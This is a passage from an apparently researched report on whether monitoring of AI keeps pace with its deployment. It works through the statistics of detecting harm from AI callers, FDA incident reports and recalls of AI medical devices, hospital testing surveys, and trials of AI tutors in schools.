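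Reports from different hospitals also have to reach the same place. Suppose 100 hospitals use the AI worker and each handles 10,000 contacts a day. If every hospital passed its reports to the vendor, the vendor would receive three in about six days. A hospital relying only on its own reports would wait 600 days on average to receive three.

All these numbers are averages, and chance makes a large difference when staff wait for only three reports. The third report comes after an average of 60 harms, but in 19 cases out of 20 the number would lie between about 14 and 140. A vendor that learned of a fault after 14 injuries might credit its monitoring when it had been lucky.

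Comparing the number of people harmed by small and large services can also mislead, because each patient's risk is the same, one in 100,000. The large service in the table harms 11 times as many people before correction because it handles 66 million contacts in that time, compared with about 6 million in the small one. If the AI worker also prevents two injuries for every one it causes, the large service prevents 1,320 while it causes 660. Fast deployment is a disadvantage mainly for people who could have waited for the corrected version without much loss. A call about a routine screening test in March could usually have waited until June, but a call to someone who has just come home after surgery can't wait.

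### When the same harm also happens without AI

Three reports are enough to raise suspicion only if the harm is unusual. Some patients always develop blood clots after surgery, so three cases among an AI caller's patients would not make anyone suspect it. To find out whether the AI causes additional clots, a hospital has to compare the patients the AI called with similar patients a nurse called.

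Suppose 1.0% of patients end up in an emergency department within a month of a nurse's call, and the AI worker raises this to 1.2%. The number of patients needed in each group is

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the hospital an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. For 1.0% and 1.2%, n is about 43,000. The table compares this with a larger and a smaller effect.

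| Rate after an AI call (1.0% after a nurse's call) | Patients needed in each group | Extra emergency visits in the AI group |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 2,300 | 23 |
| 1.2% | 43,000 | 86 |
| 1.1% | 163,000 | 163 |

The smaller a fault's effect, the more people it harms before it is statistically detectable. A fault that doubled the rate of emergency visits would be detectable after about 23 extra visits, while one that raised the rate by a tenth would cause about 163 before it could be detected.

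A large service can collect this many patients quickly. At 1,000 calls a day, half of them made by nurses, the comparison between 1.0% and 1.2% would take about three months. At a million calls a day, it would take a couple of hours, plus a month of waiting for any emergency visits. During that month, the AI worker would make another 15 million calls and cause about 30,000 extra visits.

Mass deployment can also remove the comparison group. If a hospital hands all its calls to the AI worker at once, it no longer has patients who had a call from a nurse. It could use the previous year's patients instead, but a difference of 0.2 percentage points could then come from a bad flu season or a change in how early surgeons send people home. A hospital can keep a comparison group by leaving a random tenth of its calls with nurses for the first few months. It gives up some of the savings and makes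 nine AI calls for every nurse call, but each group can still reach a useful size.

### What a spot check is likely to include

Spot checks can reveal a failure before it harms anyone, if the sample includes it. Suppose an AI worker gives the wrong dose in seven calls in a month, and nurses review a random 10% of all calls. Each of the seven has a 90% chance of being left out, so the chance that all seven are left out is 0.9⁷, or 48%. The nurses therefore have a 52% chance of reviewing at least one.

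That is only slightly better than an even chance, and it depends on the nurses recognising every error they hear. If they miss three out of four, as the physicians in Ratwani's simulations did, the chance of finding at least one falls to 16%, the same as if they recognised every error but reviewed only 2.5% of the calls.

Hippocratic AI has used a sample of that size for one of its own checks. According to Mukherjee and colleagues, human experts reviewed a random 2.5% of calls to verify every form field that the AI worker had filled in. In two periods in late 2025, they corrected at least one field in 0.58% and 0.44% of the calls they reviewed. At WellSpan's volume of about 160,000 calls a month, such an audit would cover 4,000 calls and, at those error rates, find errors in around 20 of them, but it would probably miss a mistake that affected only seven patients.

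The rule of three also applies to spot checks. If a service reviews a share s of its calls, about 3/s faulty calls must occur for there to be a 95% chance that it reviews at least one of them. That is about 29 faulty calls for a 10% sample and about 119 for a 2.5% sample. A service can therefore work out in advance how many patients a fault is likely to reach before a reviewer sees it, and decide whether that number is acceptable for the kind of call involved, such as parking directions or doses of blood thinners.

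### Where the arithmetic breaks down

The formula assumes that harm follows soon after the contact. If an AI worker wrongly tells patients they don't need a repeat scan, a tumour may not cause symptoms for another six months. By the time the third report arrives, the AI worker has given the same advice to everyone it called in those six months. A lag of T days between contact and report has the same effect as adding T days to the correction delay, so the formula becomes k/r + v·p·(L + T). With a lag of 180 days, the total rises from 660 to 2,460 at a million contacts a day, but only from 61 to about 62 at 1,000 contacts a day.

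Dolin and colleagues treat this lag as a central obstacle even for AI systems that only make predictions. The true outcome is often delayed, expensive to obtain or never available, and significant harm may already have occurred by the time clinicians notice that a model has got worse.

The formula and the rule of three also assume that harms are independent and that p stays constant, but shared faults violate both assumptions. If an update makes an AI worker harm one patient in 1,000 for one day, it harms about one patient in a service with 1,000 contacts a day and about 1,000 in a service with a million. The larger service may get no useful warning, because the first report could arrive after those patients have been harmed.

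When the danger comes from updates, the number of updates matters more than the number of calls. Suppose a vendor has released ten updates, none of which harmed anyone, and its AI worker has made 50 million calls. The calls are strong evidence that the current version doesn't often harm people, but only the ten updates are evidence of whether the next one will be safe. The exact form of the rule gives a ceiling of 26% for the chance that an update is harmful. The vendor can lower the risk by testing each update before release.

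Clustering can also help with detection. Three similar injuries in one week at one hospital are much more likely to make someone suspicious than three spread over a year and ten states. When injuries are clustered, the staff might need only two reports, or even one, to suspect a problem.

Finally, the reporting rate can change, especially when a fault becomes public. Suppose the fault in the table harms ten people a day at a million contacts a day, and 5% of the harms lead to a report, so the vendor gets one report every two days. A newspaper then describes the first cases, and patients and doctors begin to report half of all harms. In the same week, the vendor installs a partial repair that halves the number of harms. The vendor now gets five reports every two days, although the AI worker is safer.

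Drug regulators know that trends in reports of harm are hard to interpret. *Why are there deadly drugs?* notes that reports of serious side effects to the US Food and Drug Administration rose 2.6-fold between 1998 and 2005, four times faster than outpatient prescriptions. More dangerous drugs, more diligent reporting or both could explain the rise. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cites regulatory guidance that companies should not use rates of unprompted reports to state how common a side effect is. To find out whether a repair has worked, a vendor of AI workers has to follow up a random sample of patients before and after it, because complaints could fall while harm rises, or the reverse.

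## Medicine: what incident reports, recalls and hospital surveys show

The FDA collects reports of harm from medical devices and publishes them in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Researchers have searched it several times for harm caused by medical AI, but most of what they found concerns laboratory machines, glucose meters and software that analyses scans. The reporting system began with hardware such as stents and hip implants, and many AI workers probably do not legally count as medical devices, in which case nobody has to report their failures.

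### How a harm reaches the FDA

Suppose software that looks for brain bleeds on CT scans misses one, and the patient gets worse before a second scan shows the bleed. For the FDA to learn of this, a radiologist has to go back to the original scan, notice that the software had marked it clear, and treat the miss as a product fault rather than a hard case. The radiologist then has to tell the hospital's safety office. The hospital reports the injury to the maker or the FDA, and the maker investigates and files its own report, which ends up in MAUDE.

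Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that makers have to report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause death or serious injury if they happened again. Makers usually have 30 days to report, or five if they must act to prevent a serious danger to the public. Hospitals have to report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions. If the radiologist had spotted the bleed despite the software, the hospital would not have had to report the case.

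The FDA's definition of a malfunction fits a cracked implant better than a prediction. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%. If the patient turns out to be healthy, the device may still be right, because one in five such patients should be healthy. If it gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 of them have the disease, the device is badly wrong, but no single case proves it, and the reporting system works case by case.

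Drift causes the same difficulty, because a hospital might find that a tool has become less accurate, but that is not an adverse event under the rules. Babic and colleagues propose that makers send the FDA an update every three months if they have substantially changed the training data or the conditions of use. A tool can also be so unhelpful that doctors ignore it, and then nobody has a reason to report anything.

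### AI workers outside device reporting

In US law, software is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 also exempts several kinds of software, including software for administrative work such as scheduling. It exempts software that advises a doctor or nurse too, provided that the software doesn't analyse scans or similar signals and that the professional can check the basis of the advice. In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on this exemption and relaxed its approach to software that gives the professional a single recommendation.

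The exemption for advice doesn't cover software that advises patients, so an AI caller that decides whether a swollen calf needs urgent care could count as a device. The same AI worker isn't regulated as a device when it books appointments, and probably isn't when it asks a fixed set of questions and passes the answers to a nurse. A vendor can switch it from one kind of call to another by changing its instructions, which may change its legal status even though hospitals and patients would see the same product.

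AI scribes mostly stay outside the US device rules as well, because companies sell them as documentation tools and a doctor signs the note. Under NHS England's 2025 guidance, by contrast, a scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation is likely to be a medical device. General chatbots are outside the rules, however people use them, as long as their makers disclaim a medical purpose. OpenAI, for example, says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

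Even if the doctors who treated the knee-replacement patient's blood clot suspected the automated call, they might have no device to name in a report. MAUDE could therefore contain no reports about AI callers even if those callers had harmed hundreds of people.

Without incident counts, safety organisations have to rely on judgement. ECRI, a US non-profit that investigates the safety of medical technology, publishes a yearly list of the ten worst technology hazards. In 2021 the list included bias in AI that reads medical images, according to *Evidence synthesis, digital scribes, and translational challenges for artificial intelligence in healthcare*. The 2026 list put the misuse of AI chatbots first. The ranking reflects what ECRI's experts consider most urgent and doesn't estimate how many people chatbots have harmed. Trials have provided little safety data either. *Evidence synthesis* cites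 a review of 17 studies that tested conversational AI in healthcare, only one of which reported on patient safety.

### What 943 reports contain

Babic and colleagues were the first to systematically assess how MAUDE covers AI devices. They linked 943 reports from 2010 through 2023 to a set of 823 devices, all cleared through the FDA's 510(k) pathway. Under 510(k), a maker must show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but often doesn't have to test it on patients first.

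Two products account for 594 of the reports, or 63%. A laboratory machine that identifies microbes has 319 reports, mostly of misidentified microbes, and a glucose meter that works with a phone app has 275. Babic and colleagues state that fewer than five devices account for more than 98% of the reports, but the four largest product groups in their own table add up to only 82%. By either figure, a few products account for most of the reports. The makers of the top two may have been more diligent about reporting, so the counts don't show that their products are the most dangerous.

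Many reports lack basic information, and Babic and colleagues found that the gaps were larger for AI devices than for devices in general.

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on all devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90.1% |
| Whether the reporter was a health professional | 73% | 43% |
| When the event happened | 32% | 21.9% |
| The reporter's occupation | 30% | 12.7% |

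The 73% may be too high, because the counts in the paper add up to 610 of 943 reports, or 65%. The difference between AI and other devices may also have little to do with AI. The glucose meter's users are ordinary people at home, and its maker complained that some of them refused to help with an investigation or never replied. That one product makes up more than a quarter of all the reports, so it could account for much of the gap.

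The categories are unreliable too. Makers classified 91% of the reports as malfunctions, 9% as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died had used the glucose meter, but neither report included any reason to blame the device. One injury report concerned a patient with chest pain whose earlier heart analysis had wrongly come back negative. The maker traced the error to one of its analysts rather than to the software. In several reports classified as malfunctions of the glucose meter, the user had made a mistake, such as using an expired test strip.

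A researcher who only counted reports would also miss some of the most alarming ones. A system that lets hospital staff monitor patients remotely had two reports, both classified as malfunctions. In both cases, it failed to send emergency alerts to the right people. Nobody was seriously hurt, but another such failure might seriously hurt a patient.

The FDA's MAUDE database doesn't record how often people use a device, so its reports alone don't give a rate of problems. *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, a Reuters special report, describes a navigation system for sinus surgery whose maker added AI in 2021. In the roughly three years before that, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. It has received more since, which could mean that the AI made the system worse, that surgeons used the system more often, or that they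 became quicker to report problems once it had AI. Telling these apart would require knowing how many operations surgeons had performed with each version.

Most AI medical devices have no reported adverse events. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, 5.2% of the devices cleared up to July 2023 had at least one, which is lower than for other devices cleared through 510(k), according to the study. The AI devices without reports may be safe or little used, or they may cause harm that nobody attributes to them.

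### Who recalls AI devices, and why

A recall is the correction or removal of a product already in use. For software, it may be a warning to users or a new version. Recalls are better evidence than single reports in one respect, because somebody has investigated the problem and decided to act.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) matched 950 AI devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*). They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Of these events, 109 were for diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 were for software or equipment that worked too slowly or not at all. There were fewer than 182 separate faults, because they counted a recall once for every device it covered.

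Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, found recalls for only 43 of 903 devices, 17 fewer than Lee and colleagues. Their data end about three months earlier, but that is unlikely to explain the difference. More likely, the two teams matched devices with recall records in different ways.

Both groups of researchers wanted to know whether devices with little clinical evidence are recalled more often. Lee and colleagues found that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). The odds were 5.9 times as high for devices from publicly listed companies as for those from private companies. They suggest that investors may push listed companies to launch too early, but their data can't show this. Listed companies may also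 sell more units, which would give users more chances to find a fault.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, re-analysed the 903 devices, accounting for how long each had been on the market. Makers recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one, but much of this difference disappeared when Ren and colleagues adjusted for other features, such as whether the AI was part of a machine. For devices with no reported problems, they estimate the chance of a recall within a year at 3.7% with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, with ranges of uncertainty that overlap almost completely.

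The paper's headline finding concerns a third group, devices for which information about clinical studies was missing. Their risk of recall was 1.39 times that of devices with a study, but the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so the true risk could also be lower. Ren and colleagues counted a result as evidence of higher risk if the probability of higher risk under their model was at least 80%, a much weaker standard than most medical studies use. Better testing before release probably prevents some recalls, but these two studies don't establish how many.

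### What recalls can show about pace

Within a year of clearance, 3.4% of the AI devices studied by Lee and colleagues had been recalled. Their most quoted figure, 43.4%, is the share of recall events that came within a year of clearance, and it is easy to misread as the share of devices that failed in that time. The table shows how the share of devices recalled grew, with yearly rates calculated from their figures.

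| Time since clearance | Share of devices recalled so far | Average share recalled per year in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| 3 years | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| 5 years | 8.2% | 0.9% |

The risk does seem to be highest at the start. The method behind these shares allows for different lengths of follow-up, so the pattern isn't just due to many AI devices being too new to have had a late recall. Lee and colleagues also claim that early recalls are about twice as common for AI devices as for all 510(k) devices, but this is less certain. Their comparison comes from a study of devices cleared between 2008 and 2017, most of which had probably been on the market longer and so had more time for late recalls.

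An early recall may mean that the maker sold a poorly tested product, or that someone quickly found a fault that would otherwise have gone on for years. If hospitals and makers stopped looking for faults, recalls would fall. The recall rate alone therefore can't show whether monitoring is keeping up with deployment.

Ren and colleagues searched for problems with each device in MAUDE and in safety notices that makers had published in 18 European countries. Their tables show that 29 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in MAUDE, and 22 had none in either source. Some reports may exist under a different product name. But makers often seem to learn of faults in other ways, perhaps through their own tests or a customer's complaint that never became an official report. If so, incident reports to the FDA are only a small part of the monitoring that leads to recalls.

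Recall records also give a rough idea of the correction delay. At the end of Lee and colleagues' study, 108 of the 182 recalls were still open, 20 of them after more than three years. These figures overstate the delay for many patients, because a recall can stay open while the last few customers confirm that they have installed a repair. Still, some hospitals may have used a faulty version for months after its maker learned of the fault. The delay should be much shorter for an AI worker that runs on the vendor's own servers.

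Recalls may become a worse measure of safety as more medical AI runs on vendors' servers. Lee and colleagues had to leave out software updates that makers didn't label as recalls. In Ren and colleagues' data, makers recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a machine, but only 2.1% of standalone software. Standalone software may be safer because it has no parts that overheat or break, but a company can also fix it without issuing a recall, which keeps the fault out of the recall records.

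The records also count devices rather than patients. An AI caller would count as one device whether it made 1,000 calls a day or a million. *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,247 AI devices by mid-2025, up from fewer than 100 in 2018, and Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* puts the latest figure at just over 1,500. These totals show how many products companies may sell. To judge whether monitoring keeps pace, researchers would need to know how many patients each product had handled, when each fault began and when somebody noticed it.

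### How many hospitals test their AI

Hospitals that test AI on their own patients can find faults that never reach the FDA. The best figures on such testing come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association (AHA), which Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025) analysed for the US government in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*. The survey covered predictive AI, which estimates such things as a patient's risk of returning to hospital. In 2024, 71% of hospitals used it.

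| Hospitals using predictive AI that carried out this check in 2024 | For at least a few models | For most or all models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after introduction | 79% | 58% |

The lower figures matter more, because a hospital that monitors one model out of ten counts towards the 79%. Hospitals that didn't report a check had rarely decided against it. For monitoring, 18% of hospitals answered "don't know" and only about 3% said they did none. The survey is supposed to reach the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology. If that person doesn't know whether anyone monitors the AI, a nurse who suspects an error may not know whom to tell.

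These are also self-reports, and only about half of the hospitals responded. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025) explain in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* that the question was about evaluation with the hospital's own data, a sensible standard. The question didn't cover how many patients a hospital had included, how often it repeated the check, or whether it had ever switched off a model because of the result.

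For predictive AI, the survey gives some evidence against the claim that deployment outpaces monitoring. Between 2023 and 2024, the share of hospitals with predictive AI rose from 66% to 71%. Among these hospitals, the share that tested most or all of their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%, and the share that tested for bias rose from 44% to 57%. As a result, the share of all hospitals that used predictive AI without testing most of it for accuracy fell from about 24% to 21%. Testing of these older tools, whether before or after introduction, was catching up with their use, but the figures cover only one year. The question about monitoring was new in 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare.

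Generative AI, which includes the language models behind most AI workers, has spread much faster. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025. Use of generative AI built into the electronic record nearly doubled in a year, from 32% of hospitals in 2024 to 61% in 2025. This was close to what hospitals had planned, since another 25% had intended to adopt it within a year, which would have brought the total to 57%. The researchers conclude that hospitals went far beyond their plans, but they compare the 77% for all generative AI with 2024 figures that covered only tools built into the record.

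AI scribes were by far the most common use, at 73% of hospitals. Chatbots for patients, the category closest to an AI worker, had reached 32%. Of the hospitals with these chatbots, 83% got them only from sources other than their record system's supplier, so the conversations may be stored separately from the patient's record. The survey has no category for AI phone callers, and it is unclear how hospitals that use them answered.

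Richwine and colleagues give no figures on how many hospitals test their generative AI. In the questionnaire for the 2025 survey, AHA (2025) asked hospitals what share of their generative tools they have information on, covering development, testing and use. A high share would still be weaker evidence than local testing, because a hospital can have a vendor's test results without checking the product on its own patients. The 79% figure for monitoring in 2024 therefore can't be applied to scribes and chatbots, which many hospitals have introduced since.

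Small hospitals may have the largest gap between AI use and monitoring. Chang and colleagues found that large hospitals and those in hospital groups were more likely to test their AI locally. The smallest rural hospitals, known as critical access hospitals, were slower to adopt predictive AI, which limited the number of patients that untested models could affect. For generative AI, Richwine and colleagues found no statistically significant lag at these hospitals after adjusting for other differences. A rural hospital without a data team can start using an AI scribe or chatbot but can't easily monitor it.

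### What regulators and accreditors ask for

Guidance that the FDA completed in 2024 makes it easier for companies to update AI devices. A maker can describe planned changes to its model in advance and then make them without a new application. This helps patients if the updates repair faults, but more of the safety work must then happen after release. In 2025 the agency published draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life, and that September it asked for public comments on how to measure their performance in real use. Guidance and requests for comment don't bind makers the way the reporting rules do, which may be one reason so few devices (9% in the review cited earlier) have a surveillance plan.

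The Joint Commission directly influences most US hospitals because it accredits them. In September 2025, it and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued guidance on any AI tool a hospital uses, whether or not the tool is a medical device. The guidance recommends continuous quality monitoring and confidential, voluntary reporting of AI incidents to organisations that can compare cases from many hospitals. Such a system could bring together reports about AI callers and scribes for the first time.

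In June 2026 the Joint Commission followed this with a certification programme, whose standards include monitoring and validating safety performance, according to HIT Consultant. Certification is voluntary, and the hospitals that apply first will probably be those that already monitor their AI well, so the number of certificates will be a poor guide to monitoring at other hospitals. If the Joint Commission made the same standards a condition of ordinary accreditation, hospitals without a monitoring programme would have a strong reason to start one. In its 2026 reply to a government consultation, the AHA supported standards for AI after deployment but also asked the government to remove regulatory barriers to using AI.

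The UK is stricter with device makers. Since June 2025, every company that sells a medical device in Great Britain has had to run a surveillance system based on a written plan and report serious incidents within 15 days, half the earlier limit. The regulator, the MHRA, also runs a programme called AI Airlock to work out with companies how to regulate new kinds of medical AI. One of its first projects tested a service that monitors hospital AI for drift.

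British researchers have also begun to examine incident databases. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) is a plan for a systematic review of such reports, with a co-author from the MHRA. Another co-author, Alastair Denniston, now chairs a national commission that the MHRA set up in September 2025 to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare. The commission will have to decide what those rules should cover, because the current ones apply only to devices. If a chatbot answers medical questions but has no stated medical purpose, the company behind it has no duty to report an incident in either country.

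## Teaching: harm that shows only in later learning

Medicine has databases of reported harm, though they miss most of it. Schools have nothing comparable for AI tutors, and a teacher would rarely have an incident to report. Suppose a twelve-year-old who is stuck on ¾ + ⅙ asks an AI tutor for the answer, and it replies 11/12 and shows the working. The pupil copies this down, gets full marks for the homework and gives the tutor a good rating. The transcript contains no mistake, but the pupil still can't add fractions, and this will show only in a test taken without the tutor.

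That test may be months away, and the result will also depend on the teacher, absences, help at home and what the pupil already knew. A fault that affected pupils across a whole country would be even harder to detect. If everyone used the same tutor and learned slightly less, no school would stand out, and exam boards that adjust grade boundaries each year could hide part of the fall in performance. England gives a sample of pupils a National Reference Test every year to detect such changes, but only in English and maths.

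### A maths experiment in Turkey

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in PNAS in 2025) reports the best-documented silent failure of this kind. In autumn 2023, nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes at one Turkish high school took part in a field experiment consisting of four 90-minute maths sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the pupils practised, and then they sat a closed-book exam with problems very similar to the practice problems.

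The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to one of three ways of practising. Some pupils had only their books and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The rest had GPT Tutor, which used the same model but was instructed to give hints instead of answers. Its instructions also contained the correct solution to each problem and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

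The scores below come from an earlier version of the paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. The score for each tool is its estimated effect plus the average score of pupils who had only books and notes.

| Way of practising | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without any help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

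Pupils with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the pupils with books in practice, but 17% lower in the exam. The exam loss was 5.4 points, though its size is uncertain (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 10 points). A company that tracked only practice scores would have concluded that GPT Base was a success. A survey wouldn't have corrected this, because these pupils did not think they had learned less. Pupils with GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better in the exam, although they had only matched the pupils with books.

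GPT Base was right 51% of the time when researchers gave it each of the 57 practice problems ten times. But its mistakes don't seem to have caused most of the loss. Its logical errors lowered pupils' practice scores but had no detectable effect on the matching exam problems, which suggests that pupils were copying answers without trying to follow them. A more accurate model might therefore do just as much harm while scoring better on measures of accuracy. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) also found that people did worse on their own after AI help and gave up more easily.

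Without random assignment, Bastani and colleagues could easily have missed the effect. Pupils whose grades the year before were one standard deviation above average scored about 15 points higher in the exam, a difference nearly three times the size of GPT Base's effect. About 62% of the pupils also had private tutors. A teacher looking at the results of one pupil, or even one class, could not have told how much the AI had affected them.

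The researchers found the loss in the same 90-minute session as the practice, because every pupil took an exam without the tool and some classes had practised without it. Schools may therefore be slow to notice such a loss largely because they rarely test pupils without the AI tutor. A short paper quiz at the end of a lesson would be an easy check, but a school would need many classes, some of them without the tutor, to detect a loss of five points. The quiz would also not show whether the loss lasts. In *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* (Dolan, 2026), Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, said that much more work was needed on long-term learning.

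The chat logs contained an earlier warning sign. Pupils with GPT Base mostly asked for the answer, while those with GPT Tutor more often tried the problem themselves or asked for help. A supplier could count requests for answers from the first day. A low count would not prove that pupils were learning, since those with GPT Tutor used it much as a teacher would hope but did no better in the exam than pupils with books.

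### Trials with better results

*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* describes a UK trial in which human tutors checked every message that LearnLM wrote. It reports that pupils tutored this way were better at applying what they had learned to new material than pupils taught by human tutors alone. But the trial was small, and it can't show how much pupils would have learned from uncorrected messages.

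A much larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), also had good results. It covered 7,200 students over three semesters. The researchers encouraged instructors to design whatever AI tools they thought would help their students, and the students did better in supervised, in-person exams. But this is weak evidence for a tool that a ministry gives to every school, because these instructors could adapt their tools to their own classes. Separately designed tools are also less likely to share faults, though one course usually has too few students to reveal a small loss in learning.

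An ordinary chatbot can help too. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 US undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Those allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others in a test straight afterwards and 3.9 points higher a week later. Nobody could use AI in either test.

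How the students used the chatbot may explain why the result differs from the Turkish one. Contractor and Reyes classed 61% of the AI users as working with the chatbot, mostly by asking it to explain things, and only 9% as having it do the work for them. Those who had it do the work handed in better essays than students without AI, but lost that advantage a week later, when they had to write without help. A teacher who marked only the first essay would have seen an improvement. There were probably fewer than ten of these students, and they chose how to use the chatbot, so the comparison is only suggestive.

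*StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human tutors and with no tutoring for the GRE, a US admission test for graduate courses. It found equivalent gains from AI and human tutoring, but counted differences of up to 0.25 standard deviations as equivalent. The exam loss with GPT Base in Turkey was about 0.2 standard deviations. The comparison is rough because the two studies standardise different quantities, but an AI tutor could apparently be worse than a human by a similar amount and still count as equivalent.

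A test right after the lesson can also make a tool look better than it is. Tutor CoPilot, which is based on GPT-4, suggests replies for human tutors to give during online lessons. *LLM Support for Tutors* reports that 66% of pupils whose tutors had Tutor CoPilot passed the end-of-lesson test, compared with 62% of other pupils. The study found no statistically significant improvement in end-of-year exams. The gain may have faded, or been too small to detect among everything else that affects a year's results.

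Suppliers can use later exams to choose between versions of a tutor. In a trial described in the Mack Institute's *Hamsa Bastani and Angel Tsai-Hsuan Chung On More Effective Classroom AI*, every student had the same AI tutor, but the system also personalised the order of questions for some, who scored about 0.15 standard deviations higher in the final exam. This method can't show whether the tutor is better than having no AI, but it would stop a supplier from choosing a version only because pupils like it more or finish sooner. Speed is a particularly poor guide. FutureEd's *From the Field* discusses a June 2026 working paper, not yet peer reviewed, titled "Faster Completion, Less Learning".

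Trials also take time, and suppliers replace their models in the meantime. PNAS published the Turkish results more than a year after the last session, when many pupils were already using newer models. *StudentBench* adds new AI tutors while the study is running. *Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) proposes short randomised trials that schools can run themselves, and tests the approach with Medly, an AI tutor for science exams that pupils in England take at 16. The comparison group revises as usual. A school could repeat such a trial after a major update, but short trials are least suited to detecting slow effects, such as a pupil gradually ceasing to attempt hard problems.

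### South Korea, El Salvador and Estonia

National programmes can reach every pupil in a country before trials like these have finished. South Korea introduced AI textbooks in March 2025 and removed their official textbook status that August. That was less than a school year, so no comparison of yearly exam results could have guided the decision. The companies that built the textbooks were still struggling as a result in November 2026, according to 박 (2026), in *AI교육 외치는 정부, 에듀테크는 푸대접*, an article in a South Korean technology newspaper. They had laid off developers and cut back on hiring and new projects, while a law to support the industry was making little progress. With fewer staff and less money, they are unlikely to pay for long studies of what pupils learned.

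South Korean schools still use other AI systems. 朝日新聞GLOBE＋'s *AI浸透の韓国、体育にも 個人情報の収集・蓄積に懸念* (2026), a Japanese report, describes a primary school in Seoul where sensors count pupils' pull-ups. It also describes concerns about how much personal data such systems collect. Monitoring AI tutors raises the same concerns, because detecting a delayed loss in learning requires linking a pupil's use of the tutor to exam results from later years, and so keeping the kind of long-term record that worries parents.

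In December 2025 El Salvador's government agreed with xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to make the chatbot Grok a tutor for more than a million pupils in over 5,000 public schools within two years. According to Infobae's *Estudiantes del sector público salvadoreño tendrán tutor gratuito con IA* (2026), the plan includes regular audits, but the government and xAI intend to work out the governance and safety rules during the rollout.

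The country already had a digital tutoring programme, which started in ten schools in 2024. Canal 12's *Banco Mundial destaca la inteligencia artificial en la educación* reports that it had reached about 1,000 by October 2026. That is about a fifth of the schools in the Grok plan, which was then ten months into its two years, and it is unclear how many of the 1,000 use Grok. Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026) gives a target of about 500,000 pupils for the tutoring programme, which has World Bank support and tracks learning in real time. If the tracking relies on exercises that pupils do with the tutor's help, it could be as misleading as the practice scores in Turkey.

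In September 2026 President Nayib Bukele announced that the government would extend AI tutoring nationwide and called 171 pilot schools the proof of concept. According to government figures reported in San Marino RTV's *AI a scuola*, the average marks of pupils who used the tutors were above the national average in reading, maths and science. But the pilot schools also trained their teachers and introduced new teaching methods, according to Graterol's *Bukele apuesta por la inteligencia artificial para “transformar la educación pública”*. Teacher attendance also rose from 76% to 97%, so pupils may have had a teacher present for about a quarter more lessons, which alone could have raised their marks.

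The government's final measure is the PISA tests, which compare 15-year-olds in many countries. Results are expected in 2029. If the rollout keeps to its timetable, all public schools will have had the tutor for at least a year by then, and none will be left for comparison. The government could get a better answer much sooner if it chose at random which schools join next, then tested pupils in those schools and in the schools still waiting, without letting any of them use the tutor during the test. Since it can't equip 4,000 schools at once, this would cost little extra.

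Estonia's AI Leap is smaller and has research built into it. President Alar Karis announced it in February 2025, and in the 2025–26 school year it offered a learning app called ITI to pupils in the 10th and 11th grades. About 12,500 opened an account, according to *Ivo Visak*, an article by Visak, the head of the programme. In spring 2026 between 4,000 and 5,700 of them used the app each month, and its average rating was 3.07 out of 5.

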